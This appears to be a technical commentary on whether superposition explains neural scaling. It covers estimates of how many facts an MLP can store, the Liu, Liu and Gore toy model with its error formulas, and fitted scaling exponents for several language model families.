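The constructions also give a more exact version of the chapter's claim that ten times as many dimensions can hold "way, way more than 10 times as many independent ideas". An MLP that is ten times as wide and has ten times as many neurons has 100 times as many parameters. Under the formula, if the smaller MLP held 35 million facts, the larger one could hold about 80 times as many. The increase is well over ten times because the matrices grow with the square of the width. Per parameter, the larger MLP holds slightly fewer facts than the smaller one.

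Huang and colleagues mention a construction by Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) that seems to contradict this, because the required model size grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. If the facts are arbitrary, the counting argument still applies, so the information would have to be stored somewhere this measure of size leaves out, such as the subjects' own vectors or extra digits of each parameter.

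### Whether superposition explains scaling

Sanderson and Sun say only that superposition "might explain" why models improve so much with size. If they mean that a wider model can store exponentially more facts, the evidence on capacity is against them, but superposition could explain the improvement in another way.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) supports its argument with a version of the toy model from 2022. Each feature has its own frequency, and the network has to rebuild the active features from a vector of width n. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights towards zero. Making weight decay negative pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so even rare features got a direction.

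With little superposition, the network represented the most frequent features well and ignored the rest. Its error then came from the features it had left out:

error = 4/3 × (the sum of the frequencies of all features left out)

The factor 4/3 comes from how the researchers chose the strengths of the features. How fast the error falls with the width n now depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the error falls roughly as 1/n^(α−1). For α = 1.5, a network ten times as wide has about a third as much error. If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the error may not follow a power law.

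With strong superposition, every feature had a direction and the error came from interference. An active feature j adds wᵢ·wⱼ to the reading of feature i, so the squared error depends on the squared dot product. When there are far more features than the n dimensions, the Welch bound implies that the average squared dot product can't be much below 1/n. The error therefore fell roughly as 1/n for many frequency patterns, so a network ten times as wide had about a tenth of the error. The error fell even faster when a few features were much more common than the rest, with α above 1.5.

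So the bound that rules out Sanderson's demonstration is also the best argument for his suggestion. But the improvement under this account is gradual, because doubling the width only halves the interference, whereas the number of nearly perpendicular directions would grow by an enormous factor. Liu and colleagues also found that, at width n, only about n²/2 features could have nearly the smallest possible overlap, or about 75 million at GPT-3's width.

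They then looked at four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature, with its row of the unembedding matrix as its direction, and fitted the models' prediction error to

error = C/nᵃ + a part that doesn't depend on size

The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent inferred from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models was 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1, though each is below it by about twice its uncertainty.

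The team also found that the average squared dot product between tokens' directions fell roughly as 1/n. Random vectors have the same average, so this result fits strong superposition but doesn't show that training arranged the vectors to reduce interference. Tokens are also a small and special set of features. GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens, while the argument in chapter 7 is about all the ideas a model might represent.

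The biggest difficulty is that wider models usually have more layers too, so some of their improvement may come from better processing rather than less interference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if designers balance width and depth well, the error from each should fall at a similar rate. This is an assumption, and their toy model can't test it because it has no transformer layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the fits support a connection between superposition and scaling, but that researchers have yet to establish the mechanism.

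Liu and colleagues expect width to matter less in future because models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers. They suggest that training methods which encourage superposition might let smaller models match larger ones. Training language models of the same width and depth with different amounts of superposition, then comparing their errors, would test this directly.
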